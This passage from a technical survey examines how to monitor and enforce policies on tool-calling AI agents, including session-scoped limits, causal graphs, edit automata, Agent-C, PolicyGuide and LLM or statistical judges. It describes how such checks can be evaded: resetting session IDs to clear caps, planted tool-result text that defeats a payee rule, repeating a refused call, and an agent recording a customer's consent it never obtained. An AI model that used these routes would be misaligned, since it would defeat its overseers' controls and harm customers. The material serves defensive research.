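The three collections supply the tool and action, and sometimes the object and recipient, but not the timestamp, approval number, session, states or trust domain. Kekatos and colleagues argue that recording these fields takes little extra work because the control program has them all when the agent calls a tool. It does have most of them then, but the state after the call is not available until the tool has run, so a gate cannot use it to decide whether to allow the call.

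The list has no field for the kind of event, such as a request or a response, and none that links a result to the call that produced it. AWS records both in AgentCore, where every event has a kind and a request ID. A monitor needs the kind to handle overlapping calls and the ID to check where a value came from.

### Calls that overlap

An agent can start several calls before the first one finishes. The table gives the running totals for the three $2,000 transfers in InfoQ's example from AWS, where the cap is $5,000.

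| Pending transfer | Total of completed responses | Total of requests, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0, allow | $2,000, allow |
| Second | $0, allow | $4,000, allow |
| Third | $0, allow | $6,000, deny |

The log of responses is accurate at every step, but it comes too late to enforce the cap. The total of requests is safer, although it includes transfers that later fail. An agent whose first two transfers fail couldn't make the third, despite having moved no money.

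Single-use approvals have the same problem. Under AWS's single-use policy, two transfers that start together can both pass on one approval, because neither has completed. If the policy matched requests instead, it would block every transfer. The one-bit monitor described earlier avoids both errors if it handles requests one at a time. It checks whether an approval is available and marks it as used when it allows the refund, before the refund completes. If the refund then fails, the monitor can make the approval available again.

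Recording delays can also cause wrong denials. AgentCore records a response shortly after the call completes, so if an agent requests a transfer immediately after an approval, the approval may not be in the history yet. AWS advises waiting for the first response before sending a request that depends on it.

### Where a history starts and ends

The verdict also depends on which events belong to the same history. In AWS's AgentCore, a history covers one session, and the caller creates the session ID and sends it with every request. A caller who sends a new ID starts with an empty history.

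Losing the history makes a required checkpoint stricter but weakens a cap or a ban, as with the 24-hour limit on time windows. A capped total returns to zero, and an agent that must not send emails after reading a record can send them again. AWS therefore warns that a limit within a session does not stop a determined caller who controls the session ID. A company that relies on such limits should have its own software assign the ID, where the agent cannot change it, and should keep totals that span sessions in a separate database.

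A session can also last too long. In AgentCore, a session ends after an idle timeout of 24 hours, and the caller cannot close it earlier. If a company used one session ID for several customers in a row, an identity check on the first customer could count for the second, unless the rule compares the customers.

AgentCore also ends open sessions when a developer adds or updates a temporal policy. It rejects the next request in each open session and requires a new one. This prevents AgentCore from applying new rules to a history recorded under old ones, but starting a new session also resets every total.

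If one request passes through several services, the session ID has to go with it. AgentCore forwards the ID automatically between its own components in the same account and region. A company that puts its own server between them has to write the code to forward the ID. Temporal policies do not control calls from a gateway to an agent in another account or region.

### A graph of causes

When several agents work at once, the order of events in a shared log can be accidental. Suppose a company forbids sending emails after an agent has read a customer's record. One agent reads a record while another, which has had no contact with the first, emails a different customer. The run breaks the rule if the log lists the read first but complies if it lists the email first, even though the agents behaved identically in both cases.

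PCAS, the Datalog policy checker mentioned earlier, replaces the single list with a graph of which events may have influenced which others. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) gives its full name as "Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems". Its developers, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, have since renamed it FORGE in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026).

The order comes from three sources. Events by the same agent or tool follow one another, a message comes before anything its recipient does after receiving it, and a call comes before its result. If no chain of these steps connects two events, the graph leaves them unordered. To judge a call, the monitor follows the arrows back to everything that may have influenced it. A Datalog policy can do this with a rule that refers to itself:

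`HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d)`

The symbol `:-` means "if", so an event carries secret data if it depends on an event that does. A second rule marks the original read of a sensitive file as carrying secret data. In the example above, the email does not depend on the other agent's read, so the policy allows the email. If the first agent had sent the second a message after reading the record, the email would depend on the read and the policy would block it.

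The graph records possible influence, because nobody can tell from outside which parts of its input a language model used. Each message from a model is therefore recorded as depending on every message in the history it received. When a single agent keeps its whole conversation, nearly everything earlier is a possible cause, so the graph adds little to an ordered list. The graph is more useful when there are several agents, or when an agent starts some tasks with a fresh context.

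Palumbo and colleagues tested the scope of approvals on a system in which five agents look for links between drugs and health problems. An agent must register for access before it requests drug-label data from the US Food and Drug Administration, and must register again in each new session. The policy requires the approval and the request to belong to the same session. Without the monitor, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With the monitor, no unauthorised requests went through, and the agents still reached the correct answer every time.

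PCAS also deals with the delay between an event and its appearance in the record. Before giving a verdict, the monitor waits until it has received every recorded event that may have influenced the pending call.

Rules about totals and withdrawn permissions need a shared record that the monitor checks on every call, because an action's causes can leave out events that matter. Three transfers that an agent requests at the same moment do not influence one another, so a cap that added up only the transfers among each one's causes would allow all three. If a user withdraws permission, the withdrawal should take effect even if the agent has not yet received the message. PCAS policies can handle such cases by using facts from outside the graph, such as a user's current permissions.

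The guarantee that PCAS never lets a forbidden action through holds only if every action the policy covers passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the recorded events and dependencies are accurate. A missing arrow in the graph can hide a violation, and an extra one can block a harmless call. The guarantee does not cover code that opens a network connection by a route PCAS does not intercept.

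### Text from outsiders

A log can record every message accurately and still contain false statements, because agents read emails, web pages and documents that outsiders wrote. The payee rule is vulnerable to such statements because the first version that Kekatos and colleagues tested recognised account data by its format.

In one test, the monitor was rerun on recorded attacks that the rule had flagged, with one added line of text that presented the attacker as a known contact. When the line was formatted like real data, the monitor no longer flagged 379 of 403 banking runs (94.0%). The similar rule for email recipients failed on 201 of 203 office runs (99.0%). No agent ran in this test, so it measured the line's effect only on the monitor.

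Planted text can arrive in the form of a tool result, so accepting data only from tool results does not solve the problem. The email rule already had this restriction and still failed on 99% of runs. Under a stricter rule, the monitor trusts a value only if it comes from the result of a look-up that the agent issued. The planted line did not come from any such look-up, so the failure rate fell to zero in both sets of runs.

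The stricter rules flagged exactly as many of the original attacks as before, and no more harmless runs. Tests without an attacker would therefore have shown no difference between the two versions, so a developer who relied only on such tests could easily have chosen the unsafe version of the payee rule.

The fix does not help if an attacker can forge a matching look-up or take control of the tool that answers it. A genuine answer may also include text from outsiders, such as the note a sender attaches to a payment. In that case, the monitor should take the account number from the field the bank fills in and ignore the note.

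Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions:

- a trusted contact must date from before the session;
- an approval must name the exact payee and amount;
- a new payee needs explicit confirmation.

They could not test these, because the recordings lack the necessary fields.

The log also needs protection. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's documentation calls for trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers' histories. It also calls for a retention policy, since a full history of tool calls can contain the same confidential data the rules are meant to protect.

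## Blocking or correcting the call before it runs

A monitor that detects an unapproved refund in time can block it, but the company may still owe the customer the money. The control program then has to end the run, let the agent try another call, or request the missing approval. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes such intervention from runtime verification. A verification monitor only reports what it finds, while an enforcement monitor sits between the program and the outside world and changes what gets through.

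### Ending a run, dropping a call, adding a call

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that can enforce a policy only by ending the run. His *security automaton* is a state machine that reads each step a program is about to take. If the machine has a transition for the step, the step goes ahead; otherwise, the monitor ends the program. One of his example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file, much like the ban on emails after the agent reads a record.

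A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation becomes certain after a finite number of steps. It must decide whether to end a run from the steps so far, and ending the run prevents later steps from correcting a bad start. It therefore cannot enforce a rule that allows such corrections.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave monitors more powers. The table applies their four types of monitor to the running example's violating trace, in which the agent authenticates the customer, reads the record, issues the refund, requests approval and sends an email.

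| Type of automaton | Powers | What actually runs |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | End the run | authenticate, read_record |
| Suppression | End the run or drop a call | authenticate, read_record, approval, send_email |
| Insertion | End the run or add a call | authenticate, read_record, approval, refund, approval, send_email |
| Edit | All of these | authenticate, read_record, approval, refund, send_email |

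All four outputs satisfy the approval rule, but they leave the customer in different positions. Under suppression, the agent may send an email confirming a refund that never happened, unless the monitor reports the failure to the agent. Under insertion, the monitor requests approval before releasing the refund, and the supervisor later receives a second, unnecessary request.

Insertion also depends on the supervisor agreeing, because the monitor can request consent but can't supply it. Ligatti and colleagues similarly point out that a monitor may be unable to produce some data, such as passwords and secret keys.

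The edit automaton gets the best result by holding the refund until the approval arrives. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. If a customer takes apples before paying, the monitor holds that action and releases it together with the payment. If the customer does something else instead of paying, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

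But an agent usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues have a stricter standard for such programs, which requires the monitor to let each action in a compliant run go through before it considers the next one. If the program may attempt any sequence of actions, each of the four types of automaton can enforce every safety property and no others under this standard.

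A policy may, for example, require an agent to unfreeze any account it freezes. If a monitor allows the freeze, the run may end before the agent unfreezes the account, which violates the policy. Holding back the freeze avoids this risk but interferes with runs that would have complied.

Without the stricter standard, an edit automaton can enforce any rule on runs that end. It holds back every action until the history complies, then releases what it has held. For the freezing rule, it would carry out the freeze and the unfreeze together at the end, so the account would stay open during the investigation that required the freeze. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the theory to programs that may run forever and shows that edit automata can still enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

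Blocking everything would satisfy almost any prohibition, so researchers ask for two properties in a monitor. A *sound* monitor lets only compliant runs through, and a *transparent* one does not change the meaning of runs that already comply.

### Duties with a deadline

In an example from Schneider, a seller who has taken a customer's payment may do nothing except provide the service. The automaton can block every other action, but it cannot make the seller act. After a freeze, a gate can likewise refuse every call except `unfreeze`, but it cannot make the agent unfreeze the account.

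A deadline of twenty events makes the duty to unfreeze the account a safety property. The monitor has to make the `unfreeze` call itself at the deadline, because only ending the run would leave the account frozen. This is easier than supplying an approval because the freeze call already contains the account number.

Deadlines measured in seconds are harder to enforce. Schneider notes that ending a program stops its steps but not the clock, so a monitor that can only end runs cannot enforce such a deadline. The company needs a timer outside the run, with permission to unfreeze the account or alert a person.

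Alternatively, the control program can check for an unfinished duty when the agent asks to finish, and either send the agent back to complete it or complete it on the agent's behalf. This check never runs if the agent crashes, so the timer is still useful.

### Agent-C

Agent-C, the system from December 2025 whose identity rule appeared earlier, blocks calls that break a rule and makes the model generate others. Kamath and colleagues describe a procedure with six steps:

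1. The model generates a tool name and then the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads any facts the rules need from the tools' databases.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula.
4. It gives the formula to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Z3 determines whether the trace has at least one continuation that satisfies all the rules.
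5. If it does, the tool runs and Agent-C records the output. If not, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool name and lets the model generate another call, with a penalty on repeating the rejected one.
6. After a set number of failures, Agent-C puts an error message into the model's input, and the model continues from there.

If the model proposes to open an order before identifying the customer, Z3 finds no solution, because the lookup has to come first and no later step can fix that. Agent-C then rejects the call, and the model may generate the lookup instead. Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds a solution, so it also rejects the call if Z3 reaches its two-minute time limit.

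The same method handles duties, such as the duty to unfreeze an account after freezing it. Agent-C allows the freeze because an unfreeze could still follow. When the model stops calling tools, Agent-C adds an end marker and runs Z3 again. If a duty is outstanding, the run ends with an error status. This check detects that the account is still frozen but does not unfreeze it. The guarantee that Kamath and colleagues prove for whole runs covers only runs that end without an error.

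Agent-C can go back a few words only if it has access to the model's probabilities for each next word, which commercial providers do not fully expose. With commercial models, it has to send the whole input again after each rejection. Kamath and colleagues tried both methods with Qwen3-8B. In retail tasks, the completion rate was 42.1% when Agent-C went back a few words and 36.5% when it started again. Starting again also used 31% more input.

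### What the 100% means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 ordinary tasks from τ-bench and on 34 hostile tasks they wrote, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. The "completed" rows count only tasks the agent finished without breaking the policy.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | With Agent-C | GPT-5 alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, followed policy | 93.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
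| Retail, completed | 76.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, followed policy | 70.0% | 100% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Airline, completed | 42.0% | 43.5% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Hostile retail, followed policy | 23.5% | 100% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Hostile airline, followed policy | 47.1% | 100% | 78.4% | 100% |

Over all 199 tasks, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The hostile tasks lower the starting rates. On ordinary tasks alone, both models followed the policy about 86% of the time without help. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules.

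The 100% score measures compliance with the rules as Kamath and colleagues encoded them. Agent-C blocks any call that would break one of those rules, so a perfect score follows from its design. Violating a requirement that nobody encoded would not lower the score.

A false event could also let a violation through. For actions that need the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which records that the customer agreed. The agent calls this tool itself, so if it does so without asking the customer, the trace still contains a confirmation and the rule is satisfied.

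The rise in completed tasks is more informative, because blocking could easily have reduced the number completed. But the gains are small, at one to five tasks per row. The measure also favours Agent-C, since an unguarded agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule while completing it. The results are good evidence that blocking did little to harm these models' work, but weaker evidence that it made them more capable.

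Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two other guards, using only the smaller Qwen3 models. AgentSpec checks calls against hand-written rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against the policy, written in plain English. In this test, both rejected calls they flagged as violations. The table shows the results on ordinary tasks for Qwen3-32B.

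| Guard | Retail, followed policy | Retail, completed | Airline, followed policy | Airline, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Compared with using no guard, DynaGuard doubled how often the agent followed the retail policy but cut the number of tasks it completed by more than half. AgentSpec improved both measures, and the agent completed slightly more airline tasks with it than with Agent-C. AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to facts in the tools' databases, which may explain some of the violations it missed. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones.

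Agent-C took 480 seconds per ordinary task, 44% longer than the unguarded agent's 333 seconds. DynaGuard took 494 seconds, partly because it runs a second model.

### After a refusal

Blocking reduces task success far more when the caller can't choose a different action. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) replayed scripted tool calls, without a language model, after inserting unsafe calls and tool failures. With no guard, 35.6% of tasks succeeded. The strictest rules stopped 68.1% of the unsafe calls, but only 6.7% of tasks succeeded. A script can repeat a refused call but, unlike an agent, can't choose a different one. The rules mostly concerned arguments, budgets and approvals, so the test shows how refusals in general affect task success, not how sequence rules do.

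Elkoussy and Perez measured how agents respond to refusals under AgentLTL, released in July 2026. Their compliance score is the share of the total rule weight that a run satisfies. If the approval rule has weight 3 and a rule about the closing email has weight 1, a run that breaks only the approval rule scores 0.25. In their tests, rules about order and the number of calls carried about 73% of the weight. Rules about exact argument values carried less, so that one early arithmetic mistake would not ruin the score.

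They used artificial tasks in which the tools do simple arithmetic and the agent has to call them in a prescribed pattern, with loops and branches. Seven models did 360 runs in each of three settings:

- in the baseline, nothing interferes with the run;
- under "block and warn", the monitor refuses a violating call and explains why, but allows the same call if the agent repeats it;
- under "soft block", the monitor ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

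| Model | Baseline | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings helped five of the seven models and slightly lowered the scores of the two that had done best unaided. Soft block gave the worst score for three models and the best for Qwen3.5-397B. Elkoussy and Perez write that it was worst for four models, but their figures show three.

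A run that ends early also fails every rule about steps it never reached, which lowers its score. A company would usually prefer an unfinished refund to an unapproved one, so a low score under soft block does not mean that ending the run was the wrong choice. Under block and warn, however, an agent that repeated a refused call could issue the unapproved refund. Agents rarely did this, but because it was possible, the setting does not enforce the rule in Schneider's sense.

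Ending a run can also do harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping midway through a procedure may leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the refund agent has frozen an account and the monitor then ends the run to block a refund, the customer is left without the money or access to the account.

The same score can train a model to break fewer rules. Elkoussy and Perez used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Half of the reward was for compliance, and the rest was for a correct answer and similarity to a reference run. On patterns absent from the training data, compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and correct answers from 7.7% to 46.2%. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls per run fell from 50 to 9. The results come from one model, which still broke many rules after training, so training can reduce how often the gate refuses a call but cannot replace the gate.

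### Guiding the agent before it goes wrong

A gate that checks only calls that change data may act too late. When a customer's phone has no signal, a telecoms agent should diagnose the fault, tell the customer what to change, and then check that the change worked. Because the customer makes the changes on their own phone, the agent may skip the diagnosis without making any call that the gate would check.

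Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove in *POLICYGUIDE* that a perfect verifier whose refusals are final prevents every violation if and only if it runs before each action at which a compliant run could first go wrong. If the verifier skips one such action, the agent can take that action, and no later check can make the run compliant again.

PolicyGuide, released in August 2026, follows the whole conversation. A language model first turns the written policy into a graph of steps and branches, and people check the graph against the policy. Each time the customer writes, a second model reads the conversation and moves through the graph from the last saved position until it reaches a step the agent has not completed. It then gives the agent the requirements for that step. Ordinary code stores the position, so the agent does not have to keep track of it.

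The table shows the share of τ²-bench tasks in which a GPT 5.4 agent succeeded on all four attempts. PolicyGuard, the same researchers' earlier system, checks data-changing calls against a list.

| Tasks | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecoms | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The gain is largest in telecoms, where 54.0% of the policy's requirements concern ordered steps, compared with 4.7% for airlines and 3.6% for retail. The retail gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

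The agent seems to need both the graph and a separate program that tracks its position. On a smaller set of 40 telecoms tasks, an agent with the graph in its instructions succeeded on all four attempts in 32.5% of tasks, compared with 25.0% with no help and 67.5% with PolicyGuide. A verifier with the written policy but no graph reached 35.0%.

These success rates depend on the final result, so Kang and colleagues also checked the order of steps in the 160 runs on those telecoms tasks. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of runs both succeeded and followed the required order, compared with 17.5% for the unguarded agent and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

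PolicyGuide mostly advises the agent. It intercepts the first data-changing call that the graph does not yet allow, explains what is missing, and then lets further calls through until the customer's next message. An agent can therefore issue an unapproved refund by immediately repeating the call. To enforce the approval requirement, a company could use PolicyGuide to lead the agent to the approval and put a strict gate on the refund. The guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation.

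### Building the order into the tools

A company that controls its own tools can sometimes do without a monitor. Suppose the approval system issues a token, a long random number, whenever a supervisor approves a refund. Each token can be used once, for one order, up to a set amount. The refund tool requires a token as an argument and checks it before paying.

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Refund $80 on order 17 with no token | Refused |
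| Refund $80 on order 17 with its token | Paid, and the token is now used |
| The same call again | Refused |
| Refund $120 on order 17 with a token for $80 | Refused |
| Refund $80 on order 18 with a token for order 17 | Refused |

The agent can still try the calls in the wrong order, but doing so no longer moves money. Like any other check for the rule, this one depends on history, because the token records an earlier event. But the refund service stores that history itself, so it does not need a trace or a session ID, and it refuses the unapproved refund even if the agent reaches it through a shell script. If a single database operation marks the token as used and commits the payment, two simultaneous refunds cannot share one approval.

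A stricter design removes the separate refund tool. The agent gets only `request_refund`, which sends the request to a supervisor and pays if the supervisor agrees, so the agent can't issue a refund before getting approval. The same approach works for some actions the agent is required to take later. If `freeze` takes a time limit and the bank's system unfreezes the account when the limit expires, the account reopens even if the agent crashes.

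Schneider explains that such designs are attractive because one part of a system can enforce a rule alone if every event in the rule occurs there. Nobody has to trust the other parts, and the parts exchange fewer messages. The approval rule nearly meets this condition even when another company runs the approval system, because the refund service can check a digital signature on the token.

Most requirements in the airline and retail policies also suit this approach in principle, because a tool could check them when the agent calls it. However, some of these requirements depend on what the customer said. A token can prove that a supervisor pressed a button, but a token based on the agent's own report that the customer agreed proves only that the agent reported it.

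Bans on sequences are harder to build into tools, especially when the tools have different owners. Suppose the ban is on sending emails after reading a customer's record, and different companies run the record system and the email service. The email service can't detect whether the agent has read a record. A token certifying "no record read so far" would not be enough, because the agent could obtain the token, read a record, and then send the email. To prevent this, the record system would have to cancel the token at every read, and the email service would have to check for cancellation before every message.

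Spending limits that cover several payment companies raise the same difficulty, because each company sees only the payments it handles. If the owners will not connect their systems, the company that runs the agent can route every call through its own gateway and keep the passwords there, so the agent cannot reach the tools any other way. The gateway must then record the calls to every tool and check each new call against that history, which makes it a sequence monitor.

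## Language models, statistics and people as judges of a whole run

Even with a complete history, a gateway can enforce only rules written in a form it can check. Some policies depend on meaning, such as one that lets an agent email a summary of customer feedback but not the customers' personal details. Most of the unsafe R-Judge runs that Kekatos and colleagues tested involved policies that depend on meaning. In other cases, nobody foresaw the harmful sequence, so no rule forbids it.

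Organisations can then turn to three other kinds of judge.

| Judge | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The policy and some or all of the run, as text | A verdict, usually with a reason |
| Statistical monitor | A short summary of the run so far, and figures from past runs | The estimated chance of a violation within a given number of steps |
| Person | An approval screen | Approval or refusal of the pending call |

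Language models, statistical methods and people can all misjudge a run even when the log is complete and accurate, so their error rates matter more than a formal monitor's.

### Language models that read the run

A language model can judge what people said. PolicyGuard, the verifier that Kang and colleagues built, reads the whole conversation before each call that changes data. In a version without the checklist, removing the dialogue cut the agent's completion rate on the 104 airline runs that required a change from 26% to zero. Without the dialogue, the verifier had no record of which changes the customer had agreed to.

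They also tested ToolGuard, which uses generated Python code to check a call and has no access to the dialogue. The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks in which the agent succeeded on all four attempts.

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made two of the agents less reliable because it blocked legitimate changes. PolicyGuard helped all three, although the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only three tasks. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own pending calls with the same policy and checklist, it reached 50%, so a separate verifier seems to help even when it uses the same model.

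A judge can have a high detection rate without correctly identifying what went wrong. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated refund desk where the agent must check that a customer is eligible before paying. A script produced correct runs, and a program inserted faults into copies of them, one per copy, such as skipping the eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. The judge was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

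| What the judge received | Faulty runs flagged (reply unchanged) | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the final reply | 34% to 76%, depending on the fault | 33 of 100 |
| Every step, with an instruction to check each one | 200 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

The judge in the first row could not detect the faults, because it received exactly the same text for a faulty run and for the correct run it came from. Its apparent partial success falls to zero when Mohammadi subtracts the flag rate on the matching correct runs. The same correction discounts the result of a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, which caught 99% of the faults by flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

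The result in the second row is strong, but the test was easy. With only 100 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs contained a fault, as few as 55% of the alarms might be real. The inserted faults were simpler than an agent's own mistakes. When the same model acted as the agent, the judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that had failed a rule check or ended in a wrong outcome. And because the program removed the eligibility check instead of moving it after the refund, the test doesn't show whether the judge would flag a late check.

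Even when the judge read every step, it did not check the reply properly. When the program added an invented promise to the reply, the judge caught one wording all eight times but the other three only once in 42 runs. Asking it three times and taking the majority verdict tripled the running time without a measurable gain, because most misses occurred in all three answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that using a different model as the judge helps only if its errors differ from those of the model doing the work.

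In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested how well language models judge the order of events. They wrote artificial traces in which each step describes an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, and asked whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models became less accurate once the two events were about ten steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell when the rule was more complicated, when there were more rules, or when each step contained more facts. The tests date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the newest models may do better.

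The formal monitor in *VIGIL* caught 95.8% of violations across 152 labelled runs, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score was therefore about 93%, compared with 76.8% for a language-model judge that had the full context.

More context does not always help. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) asked Claude Haiku at each step whether the agent's action was a safety violation. Their March 2026 test set has 38 violating runs and 34 safe ones.

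| What the judge received | Violating runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The current action | 20 (52.6%) | 13 (38.2%) |
| The current action and the three most recent ones | 22 (57.9%) | 16 (47.1%) |

The extra context added two detections and three false alarms, which is too small a difference to show whether it helped. A three-step window can also miss the start of a leak if the agent read the file earlier.

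Dhodapkar and Pishori's labelling of the runs may have counted against the judge. They count any irreversible external email sent after the agent has read sensitive data as a violation, whatever the email contains, so a judge that correctly recognised a harmless email would be marked wrong. They also seem not to have counted late alarms, since they say a simple keyword filter did poorly because it often flagged runs too late. But they asked the judge only whether the present action was a violation, and the steps before a leak may not be violations.

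### How false alarms add up

A judge that checks every call has many chances to be wrong. Shang and colleagues tested this kind of judge in October 2026 on VIOLA, a benchmark of recorded runs by teams of agents. The judge was a version of Qwen3-14B trained with their AgentPolicyForge framework on violations visible in a single call.

For each call, the judge received the agent's identity and the policies that applied to it. To report a possible violation, it had to quote the policy and the evidence, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. The same model then reviewed each report, and one confirmed report was enough to flag the whole run.

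The 114 runs contained 1,709 calls, about 15 each. The judge flagged 78 of the 96 violating runs (81%) and 12 of the 18 compliant ones (67%), so a flag raised the odds of a violation by a factor of only 1.2. Before the training, the judge had flagged 70 violating runs and 11 compliant ones.

Suppose the judge wrongly flags a compliant call with probability *p*. If its errors on different calls are independent, the probability that it wrongly flags a run of *n* calls is

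1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| False-alarm probability per call | Run of 15 calls | Run of 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% |
| 5% | 54% | 99% |

To keep the rate for a 15-call run at 1%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one call in 1,500.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge that misreads a clause is likely to misread it again whenever the clause applies, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs. With *p* = 1% and 15 calls per run, the share of runs with a false alarm could be anywhere from 1%, if every call in an affected run gives a false alarm, to 15%, if no run has more than one.

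If false alarms are independent across calls, the VIOLA result corresponds to a false-alarm probability of about 7% per call. A judge that never recognised a violation but raised false alarms at that rate would still flag about two thirds of violating runs. The 81% detection rate is higher, but with only 18 compliant runs, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Mohammadi's judge avoids accumulating errors because it gives one verdict on the whole run, but that verdict comes too late to block a call. A formal monitor applies a rule without random errors, however long the run is. But if a program or a language model labels the events, each label adds a chance of error.

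### Estimating the chance of a violation

The main system in Dhodapkar and Pishori's study is a statistical monitor that tries to give a warning before anything has gone wrong. It summarises the run so far in three parts:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, on a scale of five levels;
- the most powerful kind of tool it has used, from read-only tools to network access;
- whether its latest action can be undone.

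Twelve rules assign each combination one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, reading a password file is "elevated", and sending an irreversible network request afterwards is "violated".

This summary keeps little information about order. Suppose the agent sends a harmless email, reads a sensitive file and then permanently deletes another file. The summary contains sensitive data, network access and an irreversible action, so the rules return "violated", although the agent has sent nothing since it read the sensitive file.

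The monitor treats the risk levels as a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probabilities from 2,375 steps in 285 runs, nearly all by Claude Sonnet. From "mild", a run stayed at the same level 74% of the time, moved to "elevated" 13% of the time and went straight to "violated" 13% of the time. From "elevated", it went to "violated" 7% of the time. The chance of a violation within two steps of "mild" is therefore

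0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

The average chance over five steps is 46%, but it varies widely between kinds of task, so the monitor uses a separate chain for each kind.

| Kind of task | Runs that ended in a violation | Estimated chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85% from "mild", 97% from "elevated" |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% |
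| System administration | 4 of 90 | Under 5% |
| Debugging | 2 of 67 | Under 5% |

The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold. On the 72 test runs, it detected 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Each check is a table look-up that takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond, compared with 588 milliseconds for the language-model judge.

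The much simpler method of flagging every communication and data-handling run at the start might have done as well as the monitor. The test set kept the proportions of the full data, so it should contain about 20 communication runs, all violating, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them violating. Flagging all 40 would detect 36 violations with 4 false alarms, which matches the monitor's score. The results therefore do not show that the monitor can tell which runs of the same kind will violate policy.

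Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows from their model, which has no state for a finished task. A run can reach "violated" from every other state, and "violated" is the only state it can never leave. They note that real agents finish their tasks and stop, so the five-step estimates are more relevant.

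A predicted violation justifies a weaker response than a proven one. If a monitor for the refund rule finds that the pending refund has no approval, the company can refuse the call, or record a breach if the money has already been sent. An 85% prediction means only that about 85 of 100 similar runs would violate a rule within five steps. The current run has not broken a rule and may never break one.

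That is enough to justify a small, reversible response, such as reminding the agent of the policy or pausing the run until a person has looked at it, but not enough to justify recording a breach. A refund still needs its approval check when the estimate is low, because rare violations still happen. Like the state machines learned from agent logs, the estimates are based on past behaviour, so they may be wrong after the model, tools or tasks change.

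### People at the approval screen

Many agents ask a person before they take an important action, but the usual prompt describes only the next step. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues studied what else the prompt should contain. One of their cases is the report with invoice rows described earlier, where the user has allowed the agent to send the auditor only summary totals. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless.

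They tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

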